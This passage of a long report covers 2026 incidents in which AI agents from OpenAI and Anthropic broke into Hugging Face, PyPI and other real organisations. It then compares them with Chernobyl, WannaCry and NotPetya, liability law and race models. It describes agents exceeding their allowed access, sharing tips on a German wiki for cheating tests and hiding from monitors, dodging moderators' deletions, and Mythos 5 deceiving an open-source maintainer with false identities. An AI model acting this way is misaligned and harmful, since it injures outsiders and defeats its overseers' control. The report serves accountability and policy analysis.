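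Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked the company whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents in its own research network that had gained administrator access to a cluster of machines that day. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was how OpenAI discovered that its own models were the attackers.

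### What each party lost

| Party | What the agents did | What it had to do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Put a package service out of action, took over a research cluster and reached credentials for its cloud systems | Rebuilt the cluster with its database and storage, stopped all work on the main model involved and paused some training of its newest models |
| Hugging Face | Ran commands on 41 production machines, took four private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud, network and messaging systems | Rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement |
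| Owners of private data on Hugging Face | Copied rows from private datasets and at least two private files, and put some of this material in public repositories | Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens |
| Users of other online services | Took over a customer's application at the cloud company Modal to launch attacks, and stored stolen material in an account on another service | OpenAI notified the owners of the services |

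OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed, and that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. The damage was therefore much smaller than the agents' access would have allowed.

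If only serious damage counts, OpenAI was harmed first, 15 days before Hugging Face. But on May 13 one of OpenAI's agents had already used a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to look for a file, and on May 26 others used six more to create a repository on Hugging Face. If any unauthorised use of someone else's account counts, outsiders were harmed about six weeks before the takeover of OpenAI's package service.

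It is harder to say who suffered most. The agents reached the systems that Hugging Face's customers depend on, while at OpenAI they stayed in the research network. But OpenAI may have lost more money, since its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. OpenAI described the cost as significant but gave no figure, and Hugging Face hasn't published one either. OpenAI is far larger, so even a greater loss in dollars could be a smaller share of its resources.

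OpenAI also had some choice about its largest losses. It stopped training models to improve its security and check its models' behaviour, not because the agents prevented it from training, and it could decide how long to wait. Hugging Face had no choice about cleaning up.

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had already noticed its agents misbehaving inside its own network. The alert on June 27 and the outage on July 4 both came before the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI allowed testing to continue or resume after each. OpenAI was harmed first, but this warning protected nobody because the company did not understand it in time. OpenAI estimates that a monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

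Most of this account depends on OpenAI's investigation. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out a review together, but OpenAI set its terms. The review covered roughly the week of the attack and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the investigators had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who doubt that a review on these terms could be independent. The timeline of the break-in is more reliable because Hugging Face had its own records of it.

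### The Chinese model that helped Hugging Face

Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading American models through hosted access. This meant submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The company turned instead to GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model that Anthropic researchers later used in their tests of copying between household devices. It ran the model on its own servers and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the attack records from leaving the company.

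An American company's model harmed another American company, Hugging Face, which used weights from China to help investigate. Keeping American weights inside the United States would not have prevented the attack, because it did not require them to leave the country. Hugging Face would have lost the tool it used to respond if Chinese weights had been kept out.

An American open-weight model might have done the job as well, so the episode is a stronger argument for running a capable model on one's own machines than for using a Chinese one. Hugging Face has an interest in that conclusion because its business depends on open models, but it also said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

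Providers can solve part of the problem by giving vetted security teams access to models with fewer filters. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. But a provider or its government can withdraw hosted access at short notice, as happened to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June. A security team abroad that relied on this access might lose it during an emergency.

### A wiki in Germany

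OpenAI's agents had already disrupted a foreign website. For about two months they used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit, as a message board. Nolan reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits to share advice on cheating in tests, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

When the moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way around the deletions on a backup page. The edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers who investigated the episode, took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down.

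OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, but did not say when it learned of the problem.

The damage was small, but the order of events fits poorly with the claim about creators. The wiki's moderators were dealing with the agents in June, perhaps before the takeover of OpenAI's package service on June 26. Nobody has reported that this episode damaged OpenAI's systems. The company was harmed later, through bad publicity, and might not have been harmed if the story had stayed secret.

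National borders did affect who had to be told about the incident. No American law required OpenAI to disclose it, but the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

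### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In August the company found a fourth case that its first search had missed.

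All four incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, a company that checks models for security risks before release. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

The victims' losses varied widely:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
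- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in PyPI, a public library of programs written in the Python language. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets after its assigned one had shut down. It downloaded files from one organisation and planted a program for controlling a machine remotely.
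- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved stored passwords, changed account settings and reached personal data, according to a summary by the security site OffSeq.

The incidents did not harm Anthropic's own systems. The tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive systems or customer data, which protected Anthropic but not outsiders. Responding to the incidents did disrupt Anthropic's work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its training. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, but most of that effort began in April and was not a result of the incidents.

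Neither Anthropic nor the victims noticed the attacks promptly. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the attacks on them, the earliest of which dated from April. The Opus 4.6 case happened in January, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, and went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million records of its models' work and found no further cases as serious.

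PyPI's automatic defences removed the malicious package within about an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them. An ordinary company that installed the package would probably have been less prepared.

In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures, because Claude had been told that everything around it was a simulation. If that were the whole explanation, they would be ordinary accidents with a badly configured tool. But after a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded in September that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

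The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps. The researchers then replayed the point where it decided to publish the package. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model much more likely to say so, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it was on the real internet stopped it from taking its original route.

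The research model behaved better, since it ended its attack after recognising a real company's name. But the victim may have been lucky, because when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

At least one of the companies, which had no part in AI development, had its systems broken into by models from rival developers. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that one of its models had also broken into a real website during a test by Irregular, because the site's name matched the fictional target's. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that models from several customers had attacked the same site. Irregular had checked the name when designing the test but missed the match.

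### The British test

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident between July 25 and July 28, 2026. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access so they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

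In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, whose software other people use and improve. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

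AISI's *Incident Report* found no real-world harm from the incidents, but it describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases because it depended on people being careful. If the maintainer had approved the code, the project's users would have been the first people harmed, wherever they lived.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28 and stopped every run within about an hour. By then the behaviour had gone on for up to three days. OpenAI learned that its model had been involved on August 3, six days after the test ended. An American developer can therefore be among the last to learn what its model did when a foreign operator ran it, even if that operator is a friendly government.

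### Where the harm fell

The table sets out who made the model, who was running it and whose systems it harmed or targeted. All the creators are American.

| Incident | Creator | Operator | Victims or targets | Their country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | OpenAI | OpenAI | DseWiki and its moderators | Germany |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, Hugging Face, and users of several services | United States for the two companies, undisclosed for most others |
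| Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Irregular | Unnamed third parties | Undisclosed |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Irregular | An unnamed company | Undisclosed |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Irregular | A security company and other systems that installed the package | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic's research model | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Irregular | An unnamed organisation | Undisclosed |
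| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | OpenAI | Irregular | The same company that Opus 4.7 attacked | Undisclosed |
| British test | Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI, United Kingdom | An open-source project and its maintainer, with no harm found | Undisclosed |

The Hugging Face incident is the only one in which a creator reported damage to its own systems. In the others, the harm or attempted harm fell directly on outsiders. If "creator" means the developer's whole home country, the claim is better supported, because the two companies hit hardest in the largest incident are both American. But the agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it had the answers, and they would presumably have done the same if it were in Paris or Singapore.

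The table also overstates the number of separate cases. Five of the eight come from one testing company's environments, and two of those involve the same website. Developers disclosed most of the eight voluntarily, but the wiki case became public only because outsiders investigated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Many of these may have harmed nobody, and other incidents may never have come to light, so eight cases can't establish how often creators are harmed first.

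The tests were also unusual because testers had told the models to hack something, and the models lacked safeguards that ordinary users' versions have. OpenAI found that its standard instructions and software for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same exercises. A model that ran out of control while managing a company's payments or a power station might harm its operator first, because those are the systems it could reach.

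All the incidents ended while their damage was still limited, and none is known to have involved escaped weights. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in the three cases it disclosed in July. Developers and testers could stop the agents because they controlled the computers or hosted access the models depended on. By July 23 OpenAI had locked away the weights of the unreleased research model that led the attack, and two days later it ended all use of the model. No developer could have stopped the AI-driven worm in the laboratory experiments this way, because its model ran on captured machines.

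## Earlier accidents that crossed borders: who was hurt and who paid

Four older cases give a better idea of how creators and outsiders share the losses from a disaster than the AI incidents of 2026 do. Two involved escaped radioactive material, and two involved malicious software that spread around the world within hours.

| Case | Hit first | Bore most of the cost | Spread | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
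| Chernobyl, 1986 | Plant workers and firefighters | Ukraine and Belarus | Much of Europe | Each affected country paid for its own damage |
| Cosmos 954, 1978 | Canada | Canada | Three parts of Canada | The Soviet Union paid about a fifth of the cost |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Organisations in Asia and Europe | Organisations with outdated software | At least 100 countries | The victims |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Ukraine | Ukraine, multinational firms and their customers | More than 65 countries | The victims and some of their insurers |

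### Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The radiation reached the plant's workers and firefighters first, and 28 of them died of acute radiation sickness within months. According to WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), by mid-2005 scientists had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to radiation, almost all among highly exposed rescue workers. This fits the claim that a runaway technology harms its creators first, although most of these people had no say in the reactor's design or the decision to run the test.

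The same scientists concluded that the accident could eventually kill up to 4,000 people. The deaths they had already attributed to it were little more than 1% of that total. Their projection covers only the most exposed people in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. Other estimates, which use different models of how low doses of radiation cause cancer, go as high as 90,000.

The Soviet Union suffered far more from Chernobyl than any other country did, but it broke up in 1991. Belarus, which had no nuclear power station of its own, was left with heavy contamination from a reactor that officials in Moscow had designed and overseen. A UN report quoted by GreenFacts puts Belarus's spending on the accident from 1991 to 2003 at more than $13 billion. The Belarusian government has estimated its total losses over 30 years at $235 billion. So whether the accident harmed its creators most depends partly on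 whether Belarusians count as creators.

The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident. The first sign abroad was contamination in Sweden, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl*. Farmers across Europe had to destroy milk and vegetables, and Britain restricted the sale of sheep from some upland farms until 2012. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* reported that lawyers thought compensation was unlikely, though some thought the Kremlin might pay to improve its image. The Soviet government paid nothing abroad, and no government brought a formal claim. Western European governments compensated their own farmers.

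### Cosmos 954

Cosmos 954 was a Soviet naval surveillance satellite powered by a small nuclear reactor. On January 24, 1978, four months after its launch, it broke up over Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet Union lost a satellite but was never in danger from the debris.

Canada complained in its statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), that the Soviet government gave no warning and answered urgent questions late. On the day of the crash, the Soviet ambassador said that some parts might have fallen near the Aleutian Islands and that there should be no sizeable hazard. All but two of the fragments that search teams recovered were radioactive, some lethally. Nobody is known to have been hurt.

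The search and clean-up cost about C$14 million, but Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall*, an article in McGill University's law journal, explains that the government left out what it would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway, and asked for no interest. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim, without expressly accepting legal liability.

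Canada had an unusually strong case. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space is "absolutely liable" for damage the object causes on the ground, so Canada did not have to prove carelessness. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet officials admitted the satellite was theirs. Canada still waited more than three years and recovered about a fifth of what it had spent.

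### WannaCry

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency had developed to break into Windows computers. On May 12, attackers released WannaCry, a worm that spread through the same Windows weakness, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The United States later blamed North Korea for the attack.

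The WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS), although the NHS was not a specific target. It locked 34 trusts out of devices. The other 46 reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. Hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and emergency departments in five areas had to turn patients away.

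The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) estimates that the WannaCry cyberattack cost the NHS £92 million, including £73 million for computer support. Nobody had collected the costs at the time, so officials assumed that 1% of care was disrupted for a week and guessed how much technical help each organisation needed. The figure could easily be wrong by tens of millions of pounds.

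The United States, which had made the leaked tool, largely escaped the effects, according to a homeland security official at a White House (2017) briefing. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, said that Russia, China and parts of Britain had suffered badly, and that the pattern reflected "the quality of the defenses" rather than the attacker's intent.

Bossert had an interest in praising American preparations, though he admitted to some luck. A security researcher found a way to switch WannaCry off on the first evening, and warnings from Asia and Europe had given American companies time to prepare. But the British evidence supports his claim that preparation mattered. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, and NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, had urged hospitals to install it. Every infected NHS organisation was running Windows systems that were unpatched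 or no longer supported.

Nobody compensated the NHS. When a reporter asked Bossert how far the NSA was to blame, he replied "Not at all" and said North Korea had turned the weakness into a weapon. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had earlier criticised governments for stockpiling such weaknesses instead of reporting them.

WannaCry is the closest of the four cases to a leak of closed model weights. A well-guarded agency lost control of some files, outsiders used them to build malware, and hospitals in another country had to repair the damage.

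### NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies used to report their taxes. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but the attackers could not restore the files it encrypted. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva explain in *Pirates without Borders* (2020) that it combined the EternalBlue exploit with a tool that collected passwords from a computer's memory, so one unpatched computer could expose others that were fully updated.

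NotPetya spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. In Pennsylvania, the Heritage Valley hospitals lost access to their most important systems for about a week, according to the Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). SecurityWeek's *NotPetya Attack Costs Big Companies Millions* reports victims in more than 65 countries.

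The malware also reached Russia. The oil company Rosneft said the attack had hit its servers but not its production (Fortune, 2017). Russia denied responsibility, noting that Russian computers were infected too (Fortune, 2018). That is weak evidence of innocence, because a worm released in Ukraine could easily reach Russian companies that did business there. The infections do show that the attackers' own country was not safe from the attack, though there is no sign that Russia suffered as much as Ukraine.

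Estimates of NotPetya's damage are hard to reconcile. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* puts the worldwide total at as much as $10 billion, which Bossert had confirmed to Wired as a White House assessment. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET's estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. If both were right, the rest of the world would have lost only about $2 billion.

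But eight large companies outside Ukraine and Russia reported losses totaling $1.8 billion, from $15 million at the advertising group WPP to $670 million at the drug maker Merck. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that these companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits, mostly because they could not quickly find other suppliers. That makes $9.1 billion outside Ukraine, so either the worldwide total was much higher than $10 billion or Ukraine's share was much lower than 80%. ESET's figure may be a better guide to where the infected machines were than to who lost money.

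Customers of the companies that NotPetya infected lost four times as much as the companies themselves. A firm with excellent security could still lose millions because its shipping company had been careless.

Nobody has made Russia pay for NotPetya. The United States charged six Russian officers in 2020, but they were in Russia, beyond the reach of American courts. Some victims recovered money from insurers after years of argument. Merck's insurers claimed that the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded. A New Jersey appeals court rejected this in 2023, and the parties settled the next year. Since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks, so victims of a similar attack may recover less.

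### What decided where the harm fell

Fallout thins out as it travels, so people near the Chernobyl reactor generally received much higher doses than people in Sweden. A satellite in orbit passes over many countries, and where Cosmos 954 came down did not depend on who had built it. Distance mattered even less for the worms, because access matters more than distance for malicious software, as it does for an AI agent. An agent in a developer's data centre can easily reach the developer's own systems, but it can also easily reach those of any company whose passwords it finds online.

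The first victim's experience can help others only if the program spreads slowly enough for them to act on it. If a worm starts on one machine and the number of infected machines doubles every hour, it reaches 200,000 machines in less than 18 hours. If the number doubles every three days, that takes about 53 days. Zhou and Freeman expect AI models to spread across household devices at roughly the slower rate, which would leave time to warn people. An agent that attacks over the internet without copying its weights could do damage much sooner.

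The makers of dangerous software are also often better defended than the public. The United States had a head start in protecting itself against its own tool. Leading AI developers probably have much better defences than an ordinary hospital, and they can use their newest models to find weaknesses in their own systems before releasing those models. A system that spreads widely therefore has more opportunities to harm strangers than to harm its creators. But these defences help a developer less if the system starts inside the developer's network with valid credentials, as OpenAI found in the Hugging Face incident.

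WannaCry and NotPetya were attacks whose makers chose when and where to release them, so outsiders may have suffered a larger share of the harm than they would in an accident. The Morris worm of 1988 is a better guide in this respect. An American graduate student released it as an experiment, and a design mistake made it copy itself so often that it disabled thousands of computers. Most of the victims were American because most of the internet was then in the United States. A similar accident today could reach many more foreign machines.

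Any ordinary Windows computer could run WannaCry, while a leading AI model needs a server full of expensive chips, which should slow its spread and make its copies easier to find. But WannaCry was a fixed program, and a single hidden switch disabled it, whereas the AI-driven worm that Guan and colleagues tested could read about new weaknesses and rewrite its own code. Unlike satellite debris, an AI system could also respond to people's attempts to stop it.

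### What states owe one another

The best-known ruling on cross-border harm concerns a metal smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide damaged farms and forests in Washington state. Canada and the United States agreed to let a tribunal decide the case. In 1941 it held that no state may use its territory, or allow others to use it, in a way that causes fumes to do serious injury in another state. It also limited the smelter's emissions. Canada had already paid $350,000 for damage up to 1931, and the tribunal awarded another $78,000.

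The Trail Smelter ruling would be a useful precedent for a country harmed by a foreign AI company, because the tribunal held Canada responsible for a private firm's pollution. But the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence, which is easier to get when the harm comes from one smokestack. Canada had also accepted responsibility in advance. Albania, by contrast, lost a case at the International Court of Justice in 1949 over mines that damaged British warships in the Corfu Channel, and the two countries did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

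In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out more detailed duties in its articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. A state should:

- require its permission for activities that could cause significant harm abroad
- have someone assess the risk beforehand
- notify the countries likely to suffer, and consult them about prevention

The articles are not a treaty, though some of them reflect existing law. They also cover only harm caused by an activity's "physical consequences". Harm from an AI agent that shut down a foreign power station might qualify, but lawyers could dispute whether harm from one that deleted a company's records would. A government would also struggle to notify the countries at risk, because an agent could attack a computer anywhere.

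The main duty in the articles is due diligence. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm or reduce the risk, but it does not have to guarantee that no harm will happen. It owes more care when the activity is more dangerous. A government that had inspected its AI developers, set sensible rules and enforced them could owe nothing even after a disaster, while one that had ignored repeated warnings would have a much weaker defence. After its order to Anthropic in June 2026, the US government would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen serious harm from a leading model.

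In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave the duty more weight in an advisory opinion on climate change. It called the standard of due diligence stringent and said that a state may breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies. The opinion is not binding and concerns the environment, but lawyers could apply similar reasoning to AI. They would still need a court that could hear the case, and the International Court can decide a dispute only if both states accept its authority. Neither the United States nor China accepts it in general.

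### Suing the developer

A foreign victim could instead sue the developer. The victim then wouldn't need to show what the developer's government should have done, but would have to prove what the system did and that it caused the loss. Most of the evidence is in the developer's records. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that opaque systems and long chains of companies put claimants at a serious disadvantage under rules that require proof of fault.

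Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is legally unsettled. A runaway copy would be a harder case, because the victim might not know who had been running it. Even a victim who wins at home may have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment if the developer has no local assets.

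The European Union has made some of these cases easier for claimants. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to show that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. If the maker is outside the EU, the claimant can often sue the importer or the maker's representative.

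Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A company whose servers an AI agent had broken into could not claim. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may lead to disputes over open-weight models. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims sue over a developer's or user's fault, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it.

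Since January 2026, California has not let a company that is sued over harm from AI argue in its defense that the AI acted autonomously. This removes the most obvious defense for a company whose system runs out of control, though the victim still has to prove the rest of the case. The AI LEAD Act, a bill two US senators introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. It would also require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States who can receive legal papers. That requirement would help Americans harmed by foreign models, but it would not help people in other countries sue American developers.

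None of these rules helps if the defendant cannot pay. A start-up with $50 million that causes $1 billion of damage can cover at most 5% of it. Large companies can fail too. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the Japanese government had to take control of the plant's owner, Tepco, to keep it in business and able to pay compensation.

### Borrowing from nuclear insurance

Nuclear law deals with the problem by making operators buy insurance. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor operator had to carry private insurance, and the federal government covered further claims up to a limit. The Paris Convention, which applies mainly in western Europe, now requires at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the operator's country and €300 million from the member countries together. Victims do not have to prove fault, and they claim only from the operator,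 normally in the courts of the country where the accident happened.

The limits are low compared with the cost of a disaster. The convention's three layers add up to €1.5 billion, less than 1% of what Belarus says Chernobyl cost it. Limiting liability means that the public carries the risk beyond a certain point. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, which gives the industry's view, defends limits by arguing that nuclear power is valuable and could not have developed if operators bore unlimited liability.

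In November 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called on governments to make AI companies buy similar insurance. Private insurers have begun to cover some AI errors, but they have little experience to help them price the risk of a runaway system. Tran also questions whether governments should guarantee AI companies against losses as they do nuclear reactors, because taxpayers would then cover the losses of a business whose profits are private. A state guarantee might also make companies less careful.

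It would also be harder to decide who should carry the insurance for an AI system. A reactor has one operator, usually a large company, but an AI system may have a developer in one country, a small firm that modified it in another and a user in a third. If the law made the developer responsible for everything, the developer would have to pay for damage caused by changes it never saw. Making the last user responsible instead would mean that many victims had a claim against someone with no money.

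Another model is the no-fault compensation scheme set up by Covax, the programme that supplied Covid-19 vaccines to poorer countries. The scheme paid people injured by the vaccines without requiring them to sue, including people in countries with weak courts. A similar fund for AI could pay quickly for clear, limited losses, such as the cost of rebuilding a hospital's computers. It would need a definition of an AI incident and regular contributions from the companies or countries that create the risk.

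Tran proposes no particular design and expects rivalry between the United States and China to make a binding agreement difficult. Nuclear liability treaties had the same weakness, since they bound only the countries that joined. The Paris Convention and its UN counterpart, the Vienna Convention, existed when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, but the Soviet Union belonged to neither.

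## What economic models say about private and shared risk

In the older accidents, the people who caused harm abroad seldom paid for most of it. A developer that expects to pay for only part of the damage has less reason to prevent it.

### When a developer takes the risk

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a powerful AI system. It expects to gain *B* from the release. There is a probability *p* that the system will run out of control and do total harm *H*, and the developer would bear a share *s* of that harm. On average, the developer loses *p* × *s* × *H*. If it considers only its own interest, it goes ahead when

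*B* > *p* · *s* · *H*

The expected harm to everyone is *p* · *H*, which is larger whenever other people would bear any of it.

In a hypothetical case, a developer would gain $100 billion by releasing an AI model that has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The disaster would do $100 trillion of harm, and the developer would bear 5% of it. The developer's expected loss is $50 billion, half its gain, so it releases the model. The expected loss to everyone is $1 trillion, so the release would benefit the world only if customers and other people gained more than $900 billion.

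The table keeps the gain, the probability and the total harm the same and changes only the developer's share.

| Developer's share of the harm | Its expected loss | What it does | Highest chance of disaster it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | Goes ahead | 10% |
| 5% | $50 billion | Goes ahead | 2% |
| 10% | $100 billion | Has no preference | 1% |
| 25% | $250 billion | Holds back | 0.4% |
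| 100% | $1 trillion | Holds back | 0.1% |

If a large country's government treated its citizens' losses as its own, it might bear 25% of the total losses. It would then refuse a risk that a firm in the same country would take, although the country might also gain more than the firm. The claim that a runaway system harms its creators is therefore a better argument for caution when "creators" means a whole country and its government makes the decision.

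The condition does not depend on who suffers first. If the developer is harmed a month before anyone else, the developer's share of the total harm can still be 5%. An earlier loss weighs slightly more, but at a discount rate of 10% a year, one month adds less than 1%. Other people might use the month to protect themselves, which would reduce the total harm but not the developer's own loss, so the developer's decision would stay the same.

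A firm also cannot lose more than it owns. In the example, 5% of the harm is $5 trillion, but a firm worth $1 trillion can lose only $1 trillion. Its effective share is 1%, so it would accept a 10% chance of disaster. Once the firm's share of the harm exceeds its value, a worse disaster does not make it more careful. Its executives and staff may have more to lose than its shareholders, since a disaster could kill them, and many of them care about other people. Real firms may therefore be more cautious than this calculation implies.

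### Races in which careful players suffer too

The basic condition leaves out competition between rivals. A developer that holds back may lose its market to one that does not, and a state may fear losing much more. Several models add this competition. Their results show what self-interested players would do if the models' assumptions were true, but nobody has measured the chance of an AI disaster or how the harm would be divided.

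In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman assumed that every team would lose everything in a disaster. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The fastest team wins, and the more safety it has sacrificed, the more likely it is to cause the disaster. How much a team sacrifices depends on its "enmity", or how much it minds a rival winning. A team with no enmity is happy for anyone to win safely, so it has no reason to sacrifice safety. At the highest level of enmity, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as the disaster.

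In the model, if enmity is at its highest, no team knows its own skill or the others', and differences in skill matter as much as differences in safety, a race between two teams ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the figure is 80%. The teams take these risks even though they would lose everything in a disaster, because losing the race would be just as bad for them. Surprisingly, teams become more reckless if they know more about one another's abilities.

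*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) varies who suffers from unsafe development. In its model, virtual players race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies earn most. Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and avoids the cost of precautions, but a player that is always unsafe has a fixed chance of losing everything it has earned. In the "early" regime, the winner's prize can be reached soon and is far larger than any income along the way. In the "late" regime, the prize is so far off that this income matters more.

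For the early regime, the prize alone gives the result. Count a whole prize won at normal speed as 1:

| Match | Each safe player earns | Each unsafe player earns, before the risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two safe players | 0.5 | – |
| Two unsafe players | – | 0.75, because they finish sooner |
| One of each | 0 | 1.5 |

The players as a group do better by being safe once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%, because an unsafe pair's expected payoff then falls from 0.75 to less than a safe pair's 0.5. But unsafe play keeps spreading until the risk reaches 78%, because against one opponent of each kind, an unsafe player earns 2.25 in total before the risk is factored in and a safe player earns only 0.5. Between 33% and 78%, most players are unsafe even though everyone would be better off if everyone were safe. With five players in each race, the upper limit rises to 94%.

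These figures are for disasters that harm only the reckless player. Han and colleagues also modelled disasters that destroy none, half or all of a careful rival's earnings. This made little difference in the early regime, where a careful player has little left to lose because it has already lost the prize to its faster rival. In the late regime, greater harm to careful players made unsafe play slightly more common, because being careful protected them less. With the paper's standard payoffs and no inspections, a player that starts out safe and then copies its opponent has the advantage over a constantly reckless one once the risk exceeds 25% if only the reckless suffer, or 50% if a disaster ruins both players.

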